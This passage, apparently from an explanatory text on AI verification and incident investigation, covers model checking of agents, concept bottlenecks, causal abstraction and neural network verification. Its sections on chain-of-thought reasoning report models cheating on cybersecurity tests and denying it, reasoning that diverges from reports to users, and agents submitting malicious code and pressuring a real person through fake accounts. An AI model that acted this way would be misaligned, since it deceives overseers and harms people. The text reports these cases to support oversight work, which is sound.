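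Dennis and colleagues prove a different statement:

□ **B**agent ¬bad

**B**agent means "the agent believes that", so the property reads "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The property concerns only the program, so nobody has to model the warehouse. It is also close to what people ask of a human driver, who can't promise that there will never be an accident but can promise not to do anything she believes is dangerous.

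The formula is slightly stronger than the wording because it requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. A robot with a dead camera never believes that it is about to hit someone, so it satisfies the wording. It doesn't satisfy the formula, because it has no belief either way. Engineers who write such specifications should use the formula, for the same reason that the cruise control needs a positive belief that the gap is safe.

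To check a statement like this, Dennis and colleagues use a program model checker, which runs the agent's code through every possible sequence of events. Each time the agent acts, the checker tries every combination of beliefs that could arrive next. The cruise control receives four yes-or-no beliefs from outside, which makes 16 combinations at each step. A version that can change lanes receives seven, which makes 128. The checker includes combinations that look absurd, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, because a faulty sensor could report them.

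For the cruise control, they proved that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Loos and colleagues had already proved that cars in a mathematical model of a motorway don't collide if they keep to a certain formula for safe distance. In the tests of the cruise control, the same formula determined whether the agent received the belief "safe". The two proofs can therefore be combined. The agent accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe, and a gap that satisfies the formula is safe if the measurements are right.

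How useful a theorem about the agent is depends on where the agent's belief comes from. If a neural network looked at the road and output "safe", the theorem would still be true but almost useless, because the network would have made the decision and the agent would only have passed it on. Engineers get more from a layered design if the black boxes report plain facts, such as the distance to the next car, and the explicit part works out what is safe.

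### Errors that testing had missed

Dennis and colleagues also checked a program they had written earlier, without verification in mind, for small satellites flying in formation. Each satellite had thrusters on three axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines. If the pressure in one line dropped, the agent was supposed to switch to the other. They had tested the software in simulations, where a "gremlin" program caused failures at chosen moments, and in a laboratory on model satellites, which they pushed off course by hand.

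The model checker still found situations that the program couldn't handle, mostly because information was changing quickly. In one, the agent had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it learned that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster that the agent had repaired was reported broken again. The team added plans for these cases and then proved the following results on a laptop:

| Failures allowed | What the checker proved about the agent | States explored | Time |
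|---|---|---|---|
| None | It eventually believes that it is holding its position | 33 | 10 seconds |
| One particular thruster, which it can always repair | It eventually believes that it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| Any of the three thrusters | It eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 hour 18 minutes 42 seconds |

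All three results assume that the agent receives a flight plan when it asks for one, and the first two also assume that carrying out the plan brings the satellite to its position. The team wanted to prove the second result for all three thrusters but couldn't, because the calculation became too large. They also assumed that the agent reasons instantly, so new information can arrive only when it acts. They listed the possible inputs by reading the code of the abstraction engine, and hoped to automate this step because the proof wouldn't cover any input they had overlooked.

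The method has the advantage of stating many of these assumptions in the theorem itself. In another example, they proved that a robot searching a grid of nine squares for someone buried in rubble will find the person if its sensors and motors work and the person doesn't move. Without the last condition, the proof fails, since the robot and the person could keep missing each other. In the proof about the warehouse robot's decision tree, a similar assumption was hidden in the formula for stopping distance.

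### When the agent's belief is false

The warehouse robot will avoid hitting people if three claims are true:

- If a person is in the way, the agent believes that a person is in the way.
- If the agent believes this, it orders the brakes on.
- If it orders the brakes on, the robot stops in time.

A model checker can prove the claim about the agent's orders. Engineers support the claim about the brakes with physics and tests. The claim about the agent's beliefs depends on the camera network, and engineers can usually only estimate how often it is false.

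A collision requires the network, the agent or the brakes to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of their three failure rates, even if the failures are related. Suppose the network misses 1 person in 1,000, the brakes fail 1 time in a million and the proof has ruled out errors in the agent. The robot will then hit at most 1,001 people per million encounters, up to 1,000 of them because the network missed them. Further work on the agent's rules would not lower this number.

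Dennis and colleagues hoped to extend their method to sensors that are right only some of the time. For example, given sensors and actions that each have a 98% success rate, they wanted to prove that the agent has a 97% chance of never believing that it is in a bad state. They left this for future work, and even such a theorem would concern the agent's beliefs rather than the person in front of the robot.

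An obvious remedy is to give the camera more than one chance. Suppose the agent brakes if any of three consecutive images shows a person. It then misses the person only if the network misses her three times in a row. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion.

But the robot takes ten images a second, so the three images are almost identical. If the network misses a person because she is wearing a dark coat in front of a dark rack, it will probably miss her again a tenth of a second later. If the errors are fully correlated, the probability of missing her in all three images is still 1 in 1,000, the same as with one image.

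Real cameras will usually be somewhere in between. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in the first image, and *q* the probability that a miss is followed by another. The probability of three misses in a row is then *p* × *q* × *q*. The table gives the result for a robot that meets 100 people a day.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of missing a person in all three images | Average time between missed people |
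|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | About 27,000 years |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 days |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 4,000 | 40 days |
| Certain (fully correlated) | 1 in 1,000 | 10 days |

An engineer who knows only that the network misses 1 image in 1,000 can't tell which row applies to her robot. She has to measure how often misses occur in succession, using recordings of people approaching the robot rather than unrelated photographs. She may also do better by adding a different kind of sensor than by using more images. A laser scanner is unlikely to fail for the same reasons as a camera, so their errors should be closer to independent. She could connect the scanner to a runtime guard that can stop the robot regardless of the agent's output. However, every extra image or sensor adds another chance of a false alarm, so the robot will brake unnecessarily more often.

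### Models that must name what they see

A concept bottleneck model builds a similar division into a single learned model. Its first part predicts a set of named concepts from the input, and its second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. If *x* is the input, *c* the list of concepts and *y* the answer, then

*c* = *g*(*x*) and *y* = *f*(*c*).

The function *g* is normally a neural network, while *f* can be as simple as a weighted sum or a small decision tree. The concepts are a bottleneck because *f* never receives the original input. The digit-reading system of Thoma and colleagues, with its network and list of rules, has much the same structure.

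Suppose a hospital uses such a model to decide which patients with knee pain should see a surgeon. The network looks at an X-ray and scores how much the joint space has narrowed and how large the bone spurs are, each from 0 to 3. The second part doubles the narrowing score, adds the spur score and recommends a surgeon if the total is at least 6. One patient scores 2 for narrowing and 3 for spurs, so the total is 7 and the model recommends a surgeon. The doctor looks at the X-ray, decides that the network has mistaken a shadow for a spur and changes the spur score to 1. The total falls to 5, so the model no longer recommends a surgeon. She could correct the decision without knowing how the network works because the mistake was in a score that she could check against the X-ray.

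To train the model in this way, developers need examples with every concept already labelled, which for medical images usually requires an expensive specialist. The choice of concepts also limits how good the answer can be. If fluid in the joint matters but isn't on the list, the model can't take it into account. Developers could let extra information bypass the concepts, but then the record would no longer account for the whole decision. They also have to test whether each score carries only the information its name suggests.

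A concept bottleneck suits problems with one input and one answer, such as a diagnosis. It has no goals or plans, so it couldn't explain why a rover went to point C. For a machine that acts over time, engineers could use its concepts as the beliefs of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent.

### When one language model advises another

Language-model agents often mix facts and guesses in the same record. Suppose the hospital's ordering agent consults two tools before it buys a drug. A database returns "40 vials in stock", and a second language model, acting as a demand expert, returns "demand will double next week". The agent bases its order on both answers, and the record lists both as tool results. An investigator may well mistake the forecast for a fact.

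*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) uses the term "semantic laundering" for cases where a weakly supported claim gains credibility merely because it arrived through a trusted channel. The paper proposes that developers sort tools into three classes. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform what observers have reported. Generators, such as language models, produce new claims, which the agent should never treat as observations.

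Romanchuk and Bondar also present a theorem that if a system makes no such distinction, its models' claims will inevitably help to justify themselves. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, so it mainly serves to spell out what goes wrong. They conclude that better models can't solve the problem. Better models can't supply the missing labels, but a generator's output can still be useful evidence. If the demand expert has been right in 95 of its last 100 forecasts, its next forecast is decent evidence. A second model that checks the first also helps, to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Copies of the same model will often be wrong together.

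The robot's camera network doesn't fit neatly into these classes. Its output describes the world, like a sensor reading, but is a learned guess, like a language model's output. A measured error rate next to each entry would help an investigator more than the name of a class.

### Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation

In February 2023, Conjecture proposed extending this kind of design from robots to general-purpose AI. It wanted systems that are good at chess "for the same reasons humans are good at chess". The systems wouldn't need to copy the brain's neurons, and some parts could still be neural networks, as long as each part did what a person's reasoning would do at that step. People could then follow the systems' reasoning because it would resemble their own.

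The proposal requires that abstractions don't leak. An abstraction is a simplified description of a component, such as "this component turns a spoken order into a destination". It leaks if the component does something that the description leaves out. Suppose the component also makes the robot drive faster when the speaker sounds impatient. An investigator who trusted the description would read the order, find the right destination and never discover why the robot was speeding. Conjecture compares this requirement to a rule in the programming language Rust, which prevents certain dangerous uses of memory unless programmers mark that part of the code "unsafe". Under Cognitive Emulation, developers would mark black boxes in the same way.

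Commenters on the proposal asked how anyone would build such a system. Conjecture had withheld most technical details because it didn't want to help companies racing to build more powerful AI. One commenter called the proposal a list of desirable properties rather than a research agenda and wondered why anyone would adopt a method that Conjecture itself expected to be slower. Another thought the company had started about seven years too late to compete.

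Copying human reasoning can also leave some steps opaque. A strong chess player often sees a good move at once and can't say how. Conjecture accepts that, by its own definition, much of human intuition is a black box. A faithful copy of the player's reasoning would therefore include a step such as "this position looks dangerous", which developers would probably need a neural network to carry out.

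A year later, Conjecture's *2 Years* announced that the company was "all in" on the approach. Conjecture planned to break intellectual tasks into small building blocks, have combinations of language models and ordinary software perform each block "with perfect accuracy", and assemble the blocks into larger tasks. Even a 1% error rate per block would make a 50-block task go wrong in about 40% of runs, if the errors were independent. But perfect accuracy is much harder to achieve than a known error rate, especially for blocks that deal with ordinary language.

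By December 2024, Cognitive Emulation had become the last of five phases in a plan by two of the company's founders, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024). The plan began with practical tools. These were a platform called Tactics for running small AI programs and a programming language called CTAC, which Leahy and Alfour described as an early proof of concept. People would be able to review a program before it ran, pause it while it ran and study its trace afterwards.

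They also pointed out a way such systems can become less legible. Voyager, a system that used GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft, wrote short programs for individual skills and built new skills out of old ones. GPT-4 acted in the game only through these programs, so people could read everything it did there. Early skills had sensible names like "craftChest", but later ones included "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A trace made of hundreds of overlapping skills like that would be hard to follow.

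In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was ending and joined ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI. The requirement that black boxes be marked and abstractions not leak doesn't depend on the rest of the programme, and engineers can apply it to much simpler systems.

### Choosing a useful level

The right level of detail depends on what someone wants to find out. Suppose the warehouse robot has hit a person, and the log of the agent's beliefs and plans shows that it drove on because it believed the way was clear. That is enough for a manager who wants to know whether someone had switched off the braking rule. An investigator who wants to know why the belief was false also needs the image the network received and the output it gave. A list of the network's multiplications wouldn't help her.

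She can use these to find the faulty part without looking inside the network. If the image clearly shows a person but the network's output was "no person", the network was wrong. If the output was right but the agent didn't add the belief, the fault is in the abstraction engine. If the agent held the belief but kept driving, one of its plans is wrong or missing. If it ordered braking but the robot didn't stop, she should check the brakes. A single network that turned images directly into steering and braking would have no such intermediate steps for her to check.

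She also needs to know what each black box was supposed to do and how often it fails. The robot's developers could keep a register like this one:

| Black box | Input | Output | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network | One image | "Person ahead": yes or no | Misses 1 person in 1,000 in normal light and 1 in 50 in dim light |
| Speech recogniser | Two seconds of sound | One of 12 orders, or "not understood" | Gives the wrong order 1 time in 200 |

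Developers should report the error rate together with the conditions in which they measured it. If the collision happened while half the lights were off, a miss was 20 times as likely as usual, and the investigator would ask why the robot was allowed to drive at full speed in such poor light. If the lights were on and the network had missed six people in a week, she would suspect that something had changed since the tests, such as the lens getting dirty or people wearing a new uniform.

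The last column is much harder to fill in for a language model that receives a request in plain English and returns a plan of 30 steps, because the possible requests are countless and people may disagree about whether a plan is good. Developers can make the problem easier by giving the model narrower jobs, such as picking one of 12 orders, and having ordinary code assemble the plan. If they can't divide the task this way, the trace will show that the model proposed the plan, but the investigator won't know how far to trust it.

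## Does the trace show what the system really did?

A trace can be easy to follow but false. Suppose a second warehouse robot uses one network to turn camera images straight into braking commands, and a screen shows "person detected" whenever the robot brakes for someone. The network may be responding to people, or to the orange safety vests that nearly everyone in the warehouse wears. An investigator can't tell which from the screen, but she can find the units that supposedly register a person, set them to "no person" and give the network the same image again. If the robot still brakes, the displayed reason was wrong.

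### Swapping a step between two runs

Causal abstraction is a formal version of this experiment. It compares a system with a short algorithm meant to describe how the system works. The algorithm is faithful if changing one of its steps has the same effect on its output as the matching change inside the system has on the system's output.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the test with a network that adds three single-digit numbers. A person might add the first two numbers and then the third. To find out whether the network does the same, researchers guess that a certain group of units, L1, holds the sum of the first two. They then take three steps:

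1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and save the values at L1, which should stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the values at L1 with the saved ones before the network finishes.

In the account, the swapped sum gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12, even though that is the wrong answer for both inputs.

One such result doesn't settle the matter. Each number in the second input is exactly 3 higher than its counterpart in the first, so the network would also output 12 if L1 held the sum of the last two numbers. Taking the swapped values from (4, 7, 4) instead separates the possibilities:

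| What L1 holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (4, 7, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| First number | 9 | 9 |
| Second number | 9 | 11 |
| First plus second | 12 | 14 |
| Second plus third | 12 | 12 |
| First plus third | 12 | 10 |
| All three | 15 | 15 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require agreement on every pair of inputs. If *a* is the input and *a*′ is the input that supplies the swapped step, the condition is

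account(*a*, sum from *a*′) = network(*a*, L1 from *a*′) for all *a* and *a*′.

There are 1,000 ways to choose three digits, which makes a million pairs of inputs, and a computer can run them all. For larger tasks, researchers test a sample and report the percentage of swaps on which the account matches the network.

The swap makes this method stronger than an older one, in which researchers train a small extra model, called a probe, to read a quantity from the network's inner values. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may never use it.

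In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the addition test on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They trained it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes, then compared each layer with seven accounts of how the model might be adding. The model held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and had finished adding by layer 11. Between those layers, every account of a partial sum was only partly right. The most accurate was that the model had added the first two numbers, probably because it processes text from left to right and can't use the third number while processing the second.

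Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the model does different things for different inputs. They combined accounts, using one for some inputs and another for the rest, and found a trade-off between covering more inputs and being right more often. An account that agrees with the model on 90% of swaps may still be wrong about the decision an investigator cares about, so she should check whether it holds for inputs like the one before the accident.

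### When almost any account fits

A network may spread one quantity over many units. Researchers therefore use an alignment map to convert the units' values into new coordinates, swap some of the coordinates, and convert back. In most studies the map is linear, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old values, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on how complicated the map can be, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, which makes the test uninformative. The proof also needs some assumptions they consider reasonable, mainly that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that the later layers can still produce any output, and that the network is large enough to match the algorithm's steps.

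A complicated map between a network's internal values and the steps in an account of how it works can itself perform the calculation that the account attributes to the network. For example, a network that adds three numbers at once might be falsely described as adding the second and third first. If the values at some layer identify the input as (1, 2, 3), the map can use them to calculate 2 + 3. When a researcher replaces that sum with a different one, the map can calculate what the false account would output and choose layer values that make the network output the same. The account then passes every swap, although the network never added the second and third numbers first.

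Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can find such maps in practice. One task was to complete a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. In the account they tested, a model first works out the order in which the names appear and then picks the correct name. With complicated maps, this account agreed perfectly with language models whose weights were still random and that couldn't do the task.

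They call the result a dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in other ways, and there is growing evidence that networks do this, but researchers who allow any map will find whatever they look for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to two teams who studied the same model on the same task and published contradictory explanations that both seemed valid.

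Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but not the conclusion that causal abstraction has failed. They compare the dispute with an older debate in philosophy over whether almost any physical object can count as running almost any program. They argue that even a contrived map gives researchers real control over the network, because they can use it to work out which values to change to get a given output, but that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in untested situations. For example, someone who understands how a network checks whether a price lies between two limits should be able to predict its answers when the prices are in Turkish lira. They cite experiments in which accounts found with linear maps helped with such predictions.

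Evidence from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. When they tested their map on sentences with names absent from its training data, the agreement no longer held. A safety team could run the same check by finding a map on one set of warehouse images and testing it on images from another building.

Limiting researchers to linear maps is a weaker defence than it seemed in 2025. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found false matches using linear maps only slightly more flexible than the usual ones. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so a person carries one and gets 91. In 18 + 11, there is nothing to carry. If the model stored the carry somewhere, replacing the first sum's carry with the second's should change 91 to 81.

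They found a map for which such swaps worked well, but the model didn't seem to need the part they had found. It got 99.1% of sums right normally and 98.8% with that part removed, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. The map had joined two unrelated things: a difference in the model's inner values between sums with and without a carry, and a way of pushing the answer up or down by ten. The swap used the first to control the second, which the model doesn't do by itself. They could even use the same method to support an account in which a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

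Removing the part is therefore a useful second test, but it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. An account deserves much more trust if researchers chose a simple kind of map before they saw the results, the swaps work on new inputs, and the system fails without the part.

### Named scores that carry something else

A concept bottleneck model can also have these problems, even though its second part receives only named scores. A score can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call concept leakage.

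For example, the knee X-ray model's list of concepts leaves out fluid in the joint. If developers train both parts of the model together, the first part could learn to give a spur score of 2.0 when the joint is dry and 2.1 when there is fluid, and the second part could learn to treat the two scores differently. A doctor who saw 2.1 would think only of spurs, and if she rounded it to 2.0, she would unknowingly delete the information about the fluid.

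*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that scores can leak even if developers train the two parts separately. The researchers trained one network to judge whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. They then trained a second network to tell from these two scores alone whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the right answer to both questions was always no. The second network should therefore have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores were probabilities, and a digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than a digit that doesn't.

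The leak was larger when a concept was missing and the two parts were trained together. In an artificial task, the right answer depended on three yes-or-no facts, but the model had scores for only two. Someone who knew the true values of those two facts could rank a positive case above a negative one 87.5% of the time. The model did so 99.9% of the time, so its two scores must also have contained information about the third fact.

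Rounding every score to yes or no removes much of the hidden information. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), two of the test datasets had concepts that were irrelevant to the answer. Models with unrounded scores still did well on them, but rounding reduced accuracy to about 50%, as expected with irrelevant concepts. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even rounded values can leak information if there are enough of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form about a million patterns, so they can carry a lot of other information. Developers can also try to measure the leak. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) proposes one measure for extra information about the final answer and another for information about other concepts.

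*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers shouldn't try to remove all leakage. Lists of concepts are almost always incomplete, and a model restricted to them will make worse predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when an expert corrects a concept, and proposes training models with this in mind.

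This is a reasonable position for a hospital that wants good predictions and a way to correct them. It is less helpful to someone investigating a mistake, because the scores in the record may not account for the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions. But a model without leakage leaves a complete record of its decision, even when that decision is poorly informed, and an investigator could see from the record that fluid played no part.

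### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, looks like an ideal trace because it is in ordinary language and the model produces it while working on the task.

There is a good reason to take the trace seriously. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, using a fixed number of layers for each. If a problem needs more steps in a row than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore concludes that long chains of reasoning have to pass through the text. The argument doesn't cover reasoning short enough to fit inside the layers, or guarantee that people will understand what the model writes.

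Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning is complete in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change, so they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

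At rates like these, silence is poor evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a hint influenced an answer, and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint. If the model mentions hints it has used 25% of the time and never mentions hints it hasn't used, the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) = 43%.

Chen and colleagues used models from early 2025. Following a hint takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing the reasoning down. Traces from longer tasks could in principle reflect what the model did more accurately.

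Recent tests on longer tasks are not encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity tests, which it defines as reaching the goal in a way the task did not allow. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated. Some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated. When AISI asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

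A model's reasoning can be more accurate than its report to the user, so an investigator who has only the report can miss what the reasoning reveals. In another test, AISI gave models a history that already included reasoning about sabotage and looked at the cases where they carried on with the sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its account to the user in 65% of these cases, compared with 5 to 8% for two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

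### Text that people can't follow

Reasoning can also be useful to the model but illegible to people. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) compared 14 models. Most of them, though not the Claude models, sometimes reasoned in text that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a readable answer. This happened more often on harder questions.

Jose also made a model answer using only the legible parts of its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seem to have helped. But when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its less legible attempts were no better or worse than the others, so it isn't clear what the illegible text does.

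Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model used ordinary words such as "overshadow" and "disclaim" in ways that were hard to interpret. This problem is subtler than gibberish because a reader may not notice that she has misunderstood a familiar word.

### Reasons that don't affect the action

A model's written reasons can be legible and still have little to do with what it does. In August 2026, AISI found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test and created fake accounts to press a person to approve it. The Indian Express article *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how AISI then investigated the cause.

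AISI gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. When AISI edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. It often justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. At other times it agreed that an attack would be harmful and attacked anyway.

This resembles the swap test, except that AISI changed the evidence in the input instead of a value inside the network. If the model had attacked because the evidence suggested a simulation, evidence against a simulation should have made attacks rarer. AISI calls the pattern "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it carry on with the task. An investigator who had read only the original reasoning might have concluded that the model simply mistook the target for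 a simulation, and recommended clearer labels, which would not have helped.

### Visible reasoning may become less informative

Training can weaken the link between what a model writes and what it does. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who reads a trace therefore needs to know whether the developer rewarded or penalised the model for the content of its reasoning.

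The forum post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's statement that the reasoning of Astra, one of the company's recent models, contains less evidence of the model's misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The post predicts that reasoning will become harder to monitor over time and reports no promising replacement so far, although OpenAI is investing in other methods.

The argument that long reasoning must pass through the text would still hold for later models. But if a model can do more of its reasoning inside its layers, fewer tasks will be long enough for the argument to apply.

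### Which traces could an investigator rely on?

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues treat investigating incidents as a separate task from monitoring a running system. An investigator has some advantages over a monitor. She knows that something went wrong, can concentrate on one decision, and has time for experiments. How much she can trust a trace depends mostly on how the system produced it.

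| Trace | What it can establish | What she still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Log of inputs, commands and tool calls, kept by ordinary software | What the system received and did | Whether the sensors were right |
| Path through a decision tree or a program with explicit rules | Why the program chose the action | Whether the facts it received were true |
| Scores from a concept bottleneck | Which values the second part used | Whether the scores carried other information |
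| Account of a network's inner steps | A possible cause | Swaps, removals and new inputs similar to the accident |
| Written reasoning | Leads to follow up | Whether changing the stated reason changes the action |
| The model's answers to later questions | Very little | Everything, against the logs |

The path through a decision tree is a reliable record because the recorded steps are the ones that produced the decision. When the first robot hit the rack, no hidden process could have overruled the branch it took. A log from the agents that Romanchuk and Bondar describe has to be read with some care, because another model's guess can look like a measurement.

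Written reasoning is more useful for what it contains than for what it leaves out. If an agent's reasoning describes a plan to break a rule and the log shows that the agent then broke it, an investigator has strong evidence that the agent planned the violation, but she can conclude little if the reasoning mentions no such plan.

She can often test a stated reason by running the system again. Suppose the hospital agent's reasoning suggests that it ordered 400 vials because it mistook a monthly figure for a weekly one. Its answers may vary from run to run, so she runs it 100 times with the original stock file and 100 times with the figure clearly labelled as monthly. If the number of orders for 400 vials falls from 70 to 3, the unclear label was probably the main cause. If it falls only to 68, she should look for another cause, however plausible the reasoning sounds.

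She can do this only if the hospital and the developer have kept the same version of the model, its instructions, and everything its tools returned that day. If the developer has since replaced the model, she can read the old reasoning but can no longer test it.

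## How small must a system be to be verified automatically?

There is no fixed size above which verification stops working. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that five programs settled every case for a group of networks with up to 67 million parameters (the weights and other numbers that training sets). No program settled more than 125 of 200 cases for two image classifiers with only about 70,000 parameters each. The number of inputs, how far the rule lets them vary and how developers trained the network can all matter more than size.

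### A proof about two neurons

Most of these programs work best on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Take a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), for *x* between −1 and 1.

Suppose the specification requires that *y* never exceed 1. A person can see that this is true because *y* is *x* without its sign, but a computer has to work it out from the weights.

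The simplest method calculates a range for each value in the network, layer by layer. If *x* lies between −1 and 1, so does −*x*, and each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but doesn't prove the rule, because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent, although they can never both output 1.

Splitting the input range at zero solves the problem:

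| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(−*x*) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Between them, the two rows cover every permitted input, so *y* never exceeds 1.

The same idea works for larger networks. Once a program assumes that a ReLU's input is positive, or that it is negative, that ReLU becomes a linear function. After the program does this for every ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers can solve quickly. But each ReLU doubles the number of possible cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs may have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

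Better bounds can make some of the splits unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines gives

*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 + (1 − *x*)/2 = 1.

The *x* terms cancel, which proves the rule without any split. Lines work better than ranges here because they record that both units depend on the same *x*. They are still loose in places. At *x* = 0 they allow *y* as high as 1, while the network outputs 0. In a deep network, such gaps can grow from layer to layer.

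Programs therefore alternate between the two methods. They calculate bounds and, if these are inconclusive, split a unit or an input range and calculate tighter bounds for each part. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best programs have converged on this combination, which runs well on graphics processors (GPUs).

### How hard is the worst case?

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but a fast method for verifying every network would also give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check.

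To prove the second part, they showed how to turn logic puzzles into networks. In a puzzle of the type called 3-SAT, one has to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds, each of the form "*a* or *b* or *c*". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then test a condition:

1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + *c*)).

If all three variables are false, the result is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is 1. The network calculates "not *c*" as 1 − *c* and outputs the sum of the results. With 50 conditions, the output can reach 50 only if the puzzle has a solution, so a program that can determine whether the network ever outputs 50 can also solve the puzzle.

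It doesn't follow that verification must take exponential time. Researchers used to support such claims with the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) recounts how OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month. Whether any fast method exists for NP-complete problems is the P versus NP question, which was still open as of Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (December 2026).

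The worst case is also a poor predictor of how hard a particular network is to verify. The 2025 competition included 100 networks built from 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three programs solved all of them.

### The aircraft networks

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the right advice for each situation in a look-up table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained replacement neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

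The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers picked a set of values for the last two and trained a separate network for each combination, which made 45 networks. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

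Testers had previously run such systems through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that this wasn't enough for a network, because its inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between the tested points.

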